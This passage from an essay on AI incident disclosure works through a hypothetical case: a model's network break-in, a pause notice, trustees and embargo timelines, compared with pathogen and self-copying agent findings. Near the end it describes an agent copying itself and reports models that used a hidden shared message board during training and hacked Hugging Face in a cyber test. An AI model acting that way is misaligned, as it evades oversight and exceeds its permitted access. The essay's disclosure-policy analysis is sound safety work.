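Suppose a developer has already made agreements with three trustees in different countries, including a government testing institute. On 3 March 2027 (day 0), its unreleased model breaks into a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts and finds forty previously unknown flaws on the way. The developer cancels the model's release, pauses its training and lets only security staff use it.

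On day 2, the developer gives the trustees the encrypted evidence: the test set-up, the transcripts, the elicitation method and the forty exploits. It publishes a separate hash for each document, sends each exploit to the affected vendor and issues a pause notice.

| Field | What the notice contains |
|---|---|
| What has stopped | Release, further training, and internal use outside the security team |
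| What the developer found | The model broke into a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, with safeguards off |
| What remains uncertain | Ten attempts are few, and nobody was defending the network |
| What it is withholding, and why | The exploits, because the flaws are unpatched; the elicitation method, because it may work on other models; the transcripts, because they contain both |
| Who has the evidence | The trustees have all of it, and each vendor has the exploit for its own product |
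| What would end the pause | The institute confirms that the new safeguards block the attack |
| When the evidence comes out | Each exploit 30 days after its patch, and everything else after a review on 3 July |
| Final date | 3 March 2028, unless two trustees agree to a delay and publish their reasons |

The notice keeps the end of the pause separate from the release of the evidence. Good safeguards might let the developer resume work in May, while many of the exploits were still dangerous.

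On day 17 the institute reports that it has repeated the test and succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The original result, 7 successes in 10, is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Combining the two tests gives 13 successes in 20, which narrows the range to about 41% to 85%. In its verifier's statement, the institute gives these figures, lists the documents it has read and says whether the notice describes them fairly. Officials and rivals then no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone, more than three months before the review.

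By the review on 3 July, day 122, vendors have patched 31 of the 40 flaws. The trustees release the test set-up and edited transcripts, and readers check the set-up against its hash. Readers cannot check the edited transcripts this way because editing changes the hash, so the institute confirms that the edits removed only the exploits and the elicitation method. The trustees keep the method secret because no open-weight model yet has the same capability. In September an open-weight model does, so the trustees release the method.

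The final date falls on day 366. Two of the forty flaws are in devices whose manufacturer has closed, so they will never be patched. The trustees publish descriptions of both so that owners know to replace the devices, and agree to keep the working exploits secret for another six months. The developer would have preferred to withhold the transcripts too, but could not.

The promise to publish the evidence later works in this case because most of the hazard subsides and other people can see that it has. The table compares this case with the biological and loss-of-control findings described earlier.

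| Date | Network break-in | Pathogen procedure | Agent that copied itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer pauses training, release and most internal use | The developer does the same and moves the transcripts to a secure site | The developer stops the agent and pauses release |
| Day 2 | Notice, hashes and sealed deposit | Notice that mentions biology but no technique; the procedure goes only to the institute | The developer publishes the set-up, results and transcript, without passwords or names |
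| Day 17 | The institute confirms the result | The institute's specialists confirm the score | Other developers have run the test on their own models |
| Day 122 | Most exploits, the test set-up and edited transcripts are public | Scores and a general account of the test are public | No evidence is left to release |
| Day 366 | Nearly everything is public | The procedure is still secret, and the institute publishes its reasons | No evidence is left to release |

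The embargo on the pathogen procedure may never end, because no patch will make it safe. If the developer had promised to publish "the evidence" on a fixed date, it would have to break the promise or put people at risk. The developer should say on day 2 that the procedure will probably stay secret permanently, and promise only the scores, the general method and a yearly outside review. The institute should be the only trustee to hold the procedure, because every extra copy could leak.

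The case for an early public notice is weaker in biology because the developer could confidentially brief the health agencies and screening companies that do most of the useful work. But a public notice still makes it harder for the developer to quietly end the pause, and it lets outsiders ask which agencies the developer has told. These benefits justify the small risk of revealing that a model is strong in biology, provided the notice is no more specific than that.

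For the agent that copied itself, the first premise is false, so immediate publication is better. Other developers also need the details. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months during training, and that the company discovered this only after the models had hacked Hugging Face during a cyber test. He reports that many people became far more alarmed as they learned more about the incident. With a notice mentioning only the break-in, other developers would not have known to look for a message board in their own training systems.
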